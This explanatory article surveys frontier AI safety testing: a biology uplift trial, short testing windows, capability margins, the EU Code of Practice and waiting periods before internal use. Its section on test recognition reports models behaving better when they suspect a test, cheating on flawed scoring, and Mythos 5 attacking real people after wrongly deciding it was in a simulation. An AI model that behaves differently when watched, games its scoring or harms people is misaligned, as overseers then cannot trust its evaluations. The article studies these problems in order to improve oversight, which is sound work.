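AI made no measurable difference to the main result, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. With so few people finishing in either group, they calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

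Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports the results for individual tasks in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* These results lean slightly the other way.

| Task | Success with AI and internet | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
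| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all participants, although the AI group grew cells about six days sooner and more of its members reached almost every intermediate step. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have lowered a novice's chances a little or raised them a good deal, but it probably did not multiply them several times over.

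How people used the models matters as much as the totals. They got useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but on the DNA task the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents, which a novice would struggle to notice. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photo of their work for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A skilled user might have got much more out of the same models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

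The models tested were also out of date by the time the paper was written up. The last session was on 22 August 2025, and by the paper's date, 18 February 2026, Anthropic had moved from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not greatly change what an average novice could do in the lab, but it can't support a decision about a model released a year later.

More expert judgement would help, but experts are scarce. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's conclusions about chemical and biological risk, criticizes the expert tests because they may have involved fewer than ten people, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. The review also warns that such slow tests may become impractical or outdated as models improve faster. Another concern it raises is that Anthropic had developed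 no new automated tests for one of its thresholds since at least late May.

### Short testing windows

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups days to test new models, instead of the months it had once allowed. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them told the newspaper that they found some dangerous abilities only after two months. Some testers of the later o3 model had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made the process more efficient, partly by automating tests.

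Automation saves time on tests with a fixed set of questions, but it saves less when testers have to discover what to ask or when the task itself is long. If a test of Astra's browser attack had stopped after a day, it would have recorded a failure. Automation saves the least time on studies with human participants, since an eight-week trial won't fit into a one-month window.

A short testing period can be enough to raise concerns about a model, as it was with Astra in August. It is much less useful for showing that a model is safe, because a tester who finds nothing in a week may just have run out of time.

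Testing early can leave more time before release, but the model tested is then different from the one released. METR (2026) recorded its observations of an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them 47 days later, on the day the model was released. It judged the snapshot a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. If training continues after such a test, someone has to check that the result still holds for the released version.

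### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises or suspects it is being tested may change its behaviour, as drivers slow down when they see a police car, so the test may be poor evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. This recognition or suspicion, called test awareness, matters most for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model will cheat or exceed its instructions. It affects tests of ability less, because recognising a test can lead a model to hold back but can't enable it to do something it is incapable of.

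An ordinary language model appears able to recognize a test. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model whose weights Meta had published. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the numbers the model computes while reading a prompt. The probes could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use, which suggests that the model internally represented the difference, whether or not its answers mentioned it.

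A model's written output is an unreliable guide to whether it has noticed that it is being tested. In AI Security Institute tests cited by IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. Yet it disclosed any awareness of being tested in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers the institute's tests of models before release. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, reports that in 96 per cent of runs of one test, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. "Considered" could mean anything from a passing thought to a firm conclusion, and the figure does not measure how often the model acted differently as a result.

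In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to examine transcripts from its automated behaviour tests. The readings linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent of those for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness affected behaviour, so readers can't tell whether it made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

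A small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour. Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the sentence and 7 per cent with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 per cent. Someone who saw only the runs with the sentence would have overestimated how much better the newer model behaved, because in those runs the older model took the shortcut more than seven times as often, compared with less than twice as often in the runs without it.

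This work took a couple of days and covered one task, chosen because it seemed the most revealing, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. They do fit with other results in the same post. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of a set of tests designed to elicit cheating, compared with 30 per cent for Opus 5.5, but it still cheated on an ordinary programming task with flaws in its scoring. Developers would learn a good deal from repeating the comparison on a larger scale.

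Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during a hacking test at the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning. This is sensible, because a model that wrongly concludes it is in a simulation can cause real damage. The advice does not help when a model recognises a test and behaves well.

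Apollo Research (2026), which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, worries most about a model that can both recognise tests and deceive. Such a model could appear harmless in testing and act differently once released, and more capable models should be better at hiding that they know they are being tested. Even if a current model could do this, it may not be doing so deliberately. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in its models, but lists as limitations of this argument that the models may be aware of tests more often, and better at acting covertly, than the company believes.

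### Changes after the test

Even a perfect test result applies only to the model tested, with the tools it had at the time. Customers then connect the model to software that the testers never tried. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) examines this risk for AI agents that can plan long tasks and operate specialised biology software. The agent may lack the biological skill, and the software may be too hard for a novice to use, but together they may provide an ability that was not apparent when testers examined each one alone. Each new tool also adds more possible combinations, so no developer can test them all in advance.

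Further training changes the model. Developers usually train in distinct steps and can test each new version before releasing it. Some also let customers train a model on their own data, which can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's risk report describes filters on the training data for such services and automated tests meant to confirm that the safeguards still work, with exceptions for very few low-risk uses.

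A model that keeps learning in use would be harder to handle. Today's models normally have fixed weights, so a chatbot may store notes about a user or look up a document, but the conversation does not change the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers a coding assistant whose weights change each time a user accepts or corrects its work. Suppose users respond to its refusals by explaining that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. Over thousands of conversations, the model could learn that giving in usually satisfies the user. Its refusals would then be weaker than they were in testing, even though nobody had attacked it.

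If a model learned from every interaction, its developer would have to keep testing it after release. But the model would also learn from the tests, and might get better at passing them without getting any safer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift before someone must retest it, and separating the parts that learn from the parts that carry the safety training, though neither idea is fully developed. In its January 2026 article, the Initiative wrote that frontier models did not yet learn in use at scale and that this was probably some way off, so new tools and further training are the more immediate problem.

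### What better testing would fix

The most direct improvement is to put more effort into elicitation, using more attempts, stronger tools and versions of the model that don't refuse. A developer can do all of this without anyone else's cooperation, and it would make the score a better estimate of what the model can do on the test task. But if the task is a poor substitute for the threat, even an accurate score is a poor measure of the danger. Better elicitation also can't account for tools that don't exist yet, or show how the model behaves when nothing indicates a test.

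Outside testers bring different ideas and have less reason to want the model to pass. How much they add depends on whether they make different mistakes from the developer's own testers. In the invented example, suppose another team adds a second test that also catches half of the dangerous models. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, only 25 dangerous models pass both, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous falls from 5.8 to 3.3 per cent. If both tests miss the same 50 models, the second gives no extra protection. Two teams tend to miss many of the same models if they use similar question sets, or if a model recognises their tests equally easily.

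Outside reviewers also depend on what the developer lets them see. For Mythos 5.2, METR had ordinary remote access to the model, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher, under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), another METR review, was based solely on Anthropic's own report. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight and gave Anthropic the right to veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. But a reviewer who sees only the developer's report can find flaws in its arguments without being able to check the measurements behind them. Anthropic has since announced broader access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms in future.

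Longer access would give both kinds of tester time to find abilities that take weeks to discover. It would help the laboratory studies least, because their delay is part of the problem. A developer that waited half a year for a result would be deciding about a model that its competitors had already overtaken. Longer access also would not make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested.

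A developer can also treat unclear results as failures, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do in biology. Suppose the developer in the example tightens its weaker test this way, so that it catches 80 of the 100 dangerous models instead of 50, but clears only 630 of the 900 safe ones instead of 810. The chance that a passing model is dangerous drops from 5.8 to 3.1 per cent, but the developer now wrongly fails 270 safe models, three times as many as before. That may be acceptable if failing means adding extra filters. If it means cancelling the release, the developer will be under heavy pressure to judge the next unclear result a clear pass.

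The rule also doesn't catch the 20 dangerous models that still pass, because their results looked clear. A model that behaves perfectly because it has recognised the test produces this kind of result.

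## Capability margins: acting before a model reaches the dangerous level

In the earlier example, Heron's developer got its capability margin by acting at a lower score on the same test. A developer can also test for a weaker ability that should appear before the dangerous one and have the stronger safeguards ready before it trains the model much further.

In its 2025 policy, for example, Anthropic was worried about models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher or dramatically speed up AI progress. It tested for an easier ability, doing a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that couldn't do those tasks could hardly automate research, so one test ruled out both dangers. Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, its ASL-3 standard for protecting the weights by the time a model could do these tasks, and it would then start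 testing for the full research ability.

The plan works only if the weaker ability comes first, and early enough for the developer to notice it and finish the safeguards.

### Effective compute

To say how early a warning comes, a developer needs a way to measure how far a model is from the dangerous level. Training computation alone is a poor measure because better algorithms can produce an equally capable model with less of it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both used effective compute, which adjusts training computation for such improvements. Under Anthropic's 2025 definition, effective compute has risen by a factor of *K* when a new model improves on the relevant tasks as much as the old model would have if trained with *K* times the computation.

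Suppose a developer doubles its training computation and also improves its algorithms and data. If the new model performs as well as the old methods would have with eight times the original computation, effective compute has risen eightfold.

Estimates of how close a model is to a dangerous level depend on the tasks used to measure it. In 2023 Anthropic suggested tracking how well a model predicts text it has not seen. By 2025 it planned to use a weighted mix of material more relevant to the dangers, such as coding and science, and it called the method an open research question. If a model improves at code much faster than at text in general, an index based on general text will understate the model's progress toward dangerous hacking.

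Effective compute also misses much of what happens after pretraining. Anthropic had no way to convert improvements from fine-tuning, better prompts and better tools into the same unit, so it measured them by time, in months. OpenAI faced a related problem when it updated its Preparedness Framework. Advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep up.

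### The sixfold buffer and what replaced it

Anthropic's policy of September 2023, the first of the safety frameworks, set a numerical margin. Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at one sixth of the effective compute at which it expected a model to become dangerous. Because this sixfold margin was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, a model that narrowly avoided triggering one test should still be below the dangerous level at the next.

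If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test was too sensitive, the company could replace it, but had to publish the change before resuming training. If the model really was close to the dangerous level, Anthropic would keep training paused until it had the security measures for storing such a model in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately, and its executives would consider deleting them.

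Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) used the same idea, which it called "early warning evaluations". The company would set test thresholds low enough to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. It aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It promised an adequate buffer but gave no figure. By Anthropic's reasoning, the buffer would have needed to cover more than a sixfold rise in effective compute.

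Anthropic dropped its own sixfold figure in October 2024. It kept the fourfold test interval but lengthened the three-month interval to six months, because teams on the shorter schedule had to keep running tests when they could have been improving them. It also said the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. Under the revised policy, Anthropic had to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold, and to forecast informally how more training and better elicitation would change the results before the next round of tests. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than a fourfold rise until the safeguards were ready.

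| Policy | When the developer tests or reports | Size of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold, as a target |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Every sixfold rise, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | "Adequate", with no figure |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Every fourfold rise, or every six months | No figure, but an argument that the model is far enough below the threshold |
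| Google, April 2026 | Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and again after a material gain in ability | Adjustable alert thresholds, with no figure |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A risk report every three to six months, and extra analyses for significantly more capable models | No figure |

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the most of the original idea. The company still runs early warning evaluations, and it may test more often or move its alert thresholds if rapid progress makes the buffer inadequate. It can also move a threshold that a model has already crossed, if it judges that the model is still far from the dangerous level and that the risk is acceptable. The April version adds Tracked Capability Levels, which mark significant risks below the critical levels and call for a proportionate response. They cover weapons of mass destruction, AI research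 and misalignment, but not yet hacking.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, does not set a test interval in effective compute or a numerical buffer. Anthropic says only that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds below the one for automated research. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. Reaching High provides some warning before a model reaches Critical, but OpenAI does not define the distance between the two.

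### How long a margin lasts

If effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, it will have grown by a factor of *g*^*t* after *t* years. A margin of *B* runs out when that factor equals *B*:

*t* = ln *B* / ln *g*

The difficulty is choosing *g*. Version 3.4 illustrates normal progress with a year in which computation increases threefold and algorithms improve threefold, giving ninefold growth. If progress doubled in speed, one year would bring two years' worth, or 81-fold growth. In 2025 Anthropic roughly estimated that actual growth between 2018 and 2024 was about 35-fold a year, multiplying 4.2 for computation, 2.8 for algorithms and an informal 3 for improvements after training.

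| Growth in effective compute per year | Time for a fourfold rise | How long a sixfold margin lasts | How long a twentyfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 16.4 months |
| 35-fold | 4.7 months | 6.0 months | 10.1 months |
| 81-fold | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 8.2 months |

Doubling the speed of progress halves the time any margin lasts. If a company needs eight months to secure its weights properly, a sixfold margin lasts long enough at ninefold growth but not at the other two rates. At those two rates, the company would have to pause training while it finished the work. A developer that expects AI to speed up its own research should widen its margins beforehand, because building safeguards may not speed up as much.

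The formula also assumes steady growth, which is reasonable for the industry over several years but not within one training run. Suppose a developer trains a new model for 120 days with 12 times the effective compute of its last one, added at a constant rate. The new model matches the old one's effective compute on day 10, reaches four times that level on day 40 and six times on day 60. If the old model was just short of triggering the test, the new model uses up the sixfold margin 50 days after matching it.

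Anthropic's 2023 rule required a test in the middle of such a run. But an unfinished model is hard to test because it may perform worse than it will after its later training. Anthropic planned to fine-tune unfinished models before testing them, and relied on the buffer to cover the remaining error.

### What the margin has to cover

A margin has to allow for how much the model can grow between tests, how much people can improve it after a test, and how far the test underestimated it. Each of these multiplies the others, so the margin is wide enough only if

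*B* > (growth between tests) × (gains after testing) × (measurement error)

Here, a measurement error of 2 means the model scored only as high on the test as a model with half its effective compute should have.

A model can become much more capable after testing. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques such as better prompting, tool use and fine-tuning. Most improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, usually at less than 1 per cent of the original training cost.

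Suppose danger begins at 120 units of effective compute. A sixfold margin sets the test's trigger at 20. A model at 19 passes, and the next test is due at 76. Just before that test, the model is still well below 120. Then someone finds a technique worth a fivefold gain, and the model performs as if it had 380 units, more than three times the dangerous level. The fourfold growth between tests and the fivefold gain combine to a twentyfold increase, so a sixfold margin is far too small even if the measurements are perfect. If the test also underestimated the model by a factor of two, the margin would have to be more than fortyfold.

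Testing more often while keeping the sixfold margin would not help much, because a fivefold gain leaves only a factor of 1.2 for measurement error and growth between tests. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it rises by that much in a month. Anthropic's later policies allowed about a month just to finish a full round of tests and reach a decision.

This is close to a worst case, though. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a model as dangerous if known techniques could bring it to the dangerous level for less than 1 per cent of its training cost, so the buffer had to cover only techniques that the testers did not know about or used badly. Many of the gains in the survey came from techniques that good testers would already have applied. The gains were also measured on particular benchmarks, and a technique worth a fivefold increase on mathematics problems may do little for virology. Testing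 every three months gave Anthropic another chance to catch a new technique, and a hosted model can be given new safeguards when a new technique appears. None of this helps with stolen or published weights, because people can go on improving those for years.

### Whether the warning comes first

These calculations assume that the weaker ability appears before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) question that assumption in *Declare and Justify*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and they list the assumptions behind any claim that tests on current models can warn about future ones. These include that the weaker ability is necessary for the dangerous one, and that the gap in computation between the two is large enough for testers to detect the weaker ability before the dangerous one appears.

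The necessity assumption, that a model needs a particular skill before it can cause a given harm, seems plausible in some cases. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But nobody has a reliable way to show in general which abilities come first, and a model acting on its own might find a route to harm that doesn't require the skill testers are watching.

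Barnett and Thiergart think the gap is even harder to defend, because no method can predict its size or even show that it exists. The warning ability and the dangerous one might both depend on a third, such as keeping track of a long plan, and arrive together once the model has it. A model might also go from almost none of the warning abilities to all of them over a small increase in scale. A record of correct forecasts could give developers confidence, but there may not be many generations of models left in which to build one.

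Barnett and Thiergart's argument is about what developers can prove, and it doesn't show that gaps are usually small. Anthropic conceded much of it that same year, when it replaced its sixfold figure with its own judgement about each model. Barnett and Thiergart instead want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review them, and stop development if the justification is inadequate. By that standard, development of the riskiest systems would probably have to stop now, since the paper argues that several of the assumptions cannot be justified at present.

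The sixfold margin is also an estimate. The developer can measure when a model triggers the warning test, but no one has yet observed the level at which a model becomes dangerous.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies whose models are still behind the leading ones. It suggests that a company publish both the scores below which it is confident that a model is not dangerous and its best guess at the scores a dangerous model would get. Outsiders can then see how wide the company thinks the margin is and challenge that estimate.

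### Smooth progress that looks sudden

Some abrupt gains come from how testers score a task. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and the model has the same independent chance of success at each step.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model can improve steadily at the individual steps of an attack, but a test that counts only completed attacks will show almost no progress and then a sharp rise. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, found that many reported jumps in language models' abilities came from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring, and that finer measures showed smoother improvement.

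This is encouraging for capability margins, because a developer that scores each step can detect the danger while the completed attack is still nearly impossible. But this works only if the developer knows what the steps are, the model needs all of them, and the developer acts on the scores. A rise from 90 to 99 per cent at each step may look minor on a chart, even though the full attack goes from rarely succeeding to routinely succeeding.

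### The cyber jump of 2026

Hacking has been the hardest practical test of early warning so far. OpenAI rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, the warning level, before it rated Astra as Critical. But when Astra's test results came back, OpenAI did not yet have in place all the safeguards that Critical requires during development.

Eleven days after its first announcement about Astra, OpenAI reported that a significant number of the model's training and testing jobs were still on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. Before the summer, OpenAI's monitoring had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. Some of this security and monitoring work was prompted by the Hugging Face incident rather than Astra's scores, but a company with enough margin would have finished it earlier.

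Part of the problem was that OpenAI's definition of High, which served as the warning, does not require the company to build the protections for a Critical model. Anthropic's 2023 policy was better designed in this respect, because it barred further training of a model that triggered the warning test until the security measures for the next level were ready. OpenAI had also prepared earlier for a different danger. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, it announced the extra safeguards, tests and outside help it was arranging.

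It is less clear whether Astra's hacking ability itself appeared suddenly. The ratings rose a whole level from one leading model to the next, but levels are coarse, and a model just below a threshold can cross it with a small improvement. Irregular's challenges are a finer measure. Astra solved about two and a half times as many of them as GPT-5.6 Sol but still none of the hardest, which looks more like fast progress than a sudden jump.

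OpenAI did not say in its announcements how much effective compute had grown between the two models. If it had grown tenfold, a test at fourfold would probably have given a useful warning. If it had grown by 50%, only the three-month tests could have caught the change, even under Anthropic's old schedule. Developers could publish this comparison for past models without revealing much that helps an attacker, and it would be some of the best evidence available on how wide a margin needs to be.

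### The safety margin in the EU Code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, makes the margin a formal commitment. In the passage that METR quotes from Measure 4.1, signatories agree to define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A developer must therefore describe the next level of danger before its model reaches it.

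The same measure requires signatories to include a safety margin appropriate to the risk when they decide whether that risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, errors in the assessment such as weak elicitation, and safeguards that work less well than expected. The first two correspond to terms in the inequality above. The inequality has no term for safeguards, but including them is sensible because a developer can assess a model's capabilities perfectly and still overestimate how well its filters work.

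The Code sets no figure for the margin. A single number for every danger would be hard to defend, because nobody can measure the distance to a biological weapon and to a network attack in the same way. But requiring an "appropriate" margin leaves much to the company, and two signatories could choose very different margins for similar models and both claim to comply. How strict the requirement proves will depend on what regulators ask companies. The Code already says the margin should reflect the historical accuracy of similar assessments, so regulators could usefully ask about that. A company whose last three forecasts were too low, for example, would have to explain why its margin had not grown.

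### What a wide margin costs

A wider margin puts unneeded safeguards on more harmless models. In the example where danger begins at 120 units, a sixfold margin applies safeguards from 20 units up, and a twentyfold margin applies them from 6. If effective compute grows ninefold a year and the developer releases a model every two months, the sixfold margin covers about five harmless models and the twentyfold margin about eight. If the safeguards include filters, the twentyfold margin means that biologists and security workers will have requests wrongly blocked for more than a year before anyone needs the protection. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that there might be a substantial period in which it could not rule out a danger even though its models were not demonstrably close to it.

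A developer can also set a warning threshold at the wrong point. In 2023 Anthropic treated early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help as enough to require its ASL-3 protections. A year later it decided that the abilities it had listed did not justify those protections, and that they should instead trigger more testing and faster preparation. If a model had reached the original threshold before the change, Anthropic would have had to pause or restrict it for a reason the company now considers insufficient.

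Anthropic may well have been right to change the rule. But a company has an incentive to conclude that a limit is too strict as its models approach it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the company changed the limit because it was wrong or because it was inconvenient. The same doubt applies to Google's power to move an alert threshold that a model has just crossed. Anthropic's original requirement to publish the new test before training resumed was a useful protection because it let critics examine the test while the model was still on hold.

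The burden of a capability margin depends largely on what the developer does when the warning comes. METR's template starts with simple tests, in which a company compares its model with early-2024 frontier models and human experts on standard benchmarks. A model that scores well below them needs nothing more, provided the company has not trained it specially on chemical or biological data, so a small developer with a weak model has little to do. The company begins full testing only when a model passes one of these limits, then repeats it after every fourfold rise in effective compute and at least every six months. From that point, it also needs outside approval for each increase in scale.

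Leading developers can similarly set different margins for different responses. Protecting the weights better, testing more often and keeping unfinished filters ready for use cost the company money but hardly affect its customers, so it can start on these under a very wide margin. Refusals and access limits affect customers directly, but on a hosted service the developer can switch them on quickly if it has already built them. It can therefore use a narrower margin for those, or delay general release by some days to look for trouble. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot add safeguards later, so it cannot separate the responses this way and needs the full margin on the day of publication.

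## Waiting periods and restricted first releases

A developer can also use time as a safety buffer, by delaying all use of a finished model or by limiting who can use it at first. The delay can give testers time to study the model before the company's own staff rely on it, or give other people, such as those who maintain browsers and hospital networks, time to prepare. Hardly anyone should use the model while testers study it, but the outsiders who need to prepare should use it as much as possible, so a delay that suits one purpose can be useless for the other.

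### Waiting before a model helps to build the next one

Most current proposals for waiting periods concern AI research. Developers already use their models to help build new ones, and a badly behaved model used this way could corrupt its successor. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposed a specific way to slow down.

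Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to build better AI models. Amodei treats it as a spectrum. At one end, models write code for filtering data, as Anthropic's models have done for years. At the other, a model builds its successor, and that one builds the next, with no human intervention or understanding. He wants the law to draw a line somewhere between the two by imposing a waiting period. Developers could not use a frontier model with significantly greater abilities to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

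Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period itself, during which safety and security staff can use the model. Parekh also reports that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that staff be allowed to use a new checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days after the developer files the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. The hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, lets the auditor later check that the model in use is the one the developer filed. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies should do AI research only with models that finished training at least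 nine months earlier. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no model be allowed to help build its successor until that model has been publicly available for 90 days.

The last column of the table applies each rule to the first Claude Mythos. Anthropic put it into internal use on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the AI Futures notes blog. The dates are calculated as if the period under every rule except Patel's had started that day. Patel's starts on 9 June, when Anthropic released a public model of the same class.

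| Proposal | Length | What it blocks | When the clock starts | Earliest use in research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | Research to make future models more capable | When training ends on a model that advances the frontier | 10 March |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | Work to improve future frontier models | When training ends | 25 April to 25 May |
| Wang | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | All internal use except safety testing | When the developer files the checkpoint's fingerprint | 6 March to 25 May |
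| AI Futures Project | About nine months | Any use in AI research, ideally with exceptions for testing, safety and monitoring | When training ends | 24 November |
| Patel | 90 days | Building a successor | When the public gets the model | 7 September |

Under the nine-month rule, Anthropic's researchers would have started using the first Mythos about two weeks after the public got Fable 5.2. The AI Futures Project considers this reversal an advantage because outsiders would see what a model can do before it helps build anything.

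### How much a wait slows progress

Short waiting periods would not slow AI progress much, although Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the waits in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best AI system that has already finished its wait, which is only slightly worse than the newest one.

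Growth in effective compute gives a rough idea of how far researchers' assistant would lag behind the frontier during a wait. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the frontier advances by a factor of about 1.1 in 14 days, 1.4 in 60 days, 1.7 in 90 days and 5 in nine months. Models arrive in steps, so the real gap at any moment could be wider or narrower, but of the waits in the table, only the nine-month one would reliably leave researchers with a much weaker assistant.

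In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) made a simpler calculation. He supposed that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its own AI, and that all progress ceases during each 14-day wait. The waits would then add up to 84 days, which he considers nearly worthless given that the company could stop altogether. Gould and Bostock's figure is lower still, because their model assumes that researchers keep working during the wait. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Gould and Bostock's model, a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year.

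A government that mainly wants to slow research could also cap the share of computing power that a company may spend on making models more capable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate such a cap as about as good as a waiting period, or slightly better. A cap slows research at once, while more of a wait's effect comes later, when AI is doing more of the research. Leaving politics aside, they would use both.

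A 60-day delay may be worthwhile even if it hardly slows the industry, because people who spend that time testing a particular model could discover that it is unsafe.

### A clock can run without a test

Anthropic's trial allows 14 days, or ten working days. That is half the minimum in the EU's Code of Practice, which calls at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks, according to miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR had access to GPT-5 for the four weeks before its release and spent about three of them testing. Anthropic's period is also much shorter than the two months that one GPT-4 tester needed to find some of that model's dangerous abilities.

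A longer period would not guarantee better testing, because a developer could file a fingerprint, run its automated tests overnight and let the remaining days pass. Wang mentions an alternative, in which the wait lasts until the developer has met some condition. The two would work better together, because a company could neither declare success on the second day nor release an unexamined model just because the period had ended. The condition would have to require more than a good score, since a model that recognises its tests can produce one. It could include a list of investigations that the auditor agrees were thorough, whatever they found.

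Wang also expects the minimum to grow, because some problems take longer to appear in more capable models. These include problems that arise when large groups of agents work together, when a task runs for a very long time, or when a model keeps memories between tasks.

The exemption for safety work raises a different problem, because someone has to decide which work qualifies. Testers need the model, and security staff can use it to fix the company's own systems, but other cases are less clear. A tool that makes training runs easier to monitor may also make them faster, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work. The project would have auditors inspect what the models are doing, and would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

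### Which checkpoint counts

Anthropic's commitment depends on whether a model advances the frontier and when its training ended. Amodei's wording names nobody outside the company to judge either. A developer that kept adjusting a model could argue that training had ended weeks earlier, or that the latest version was too small an improvement to advance the frontier.

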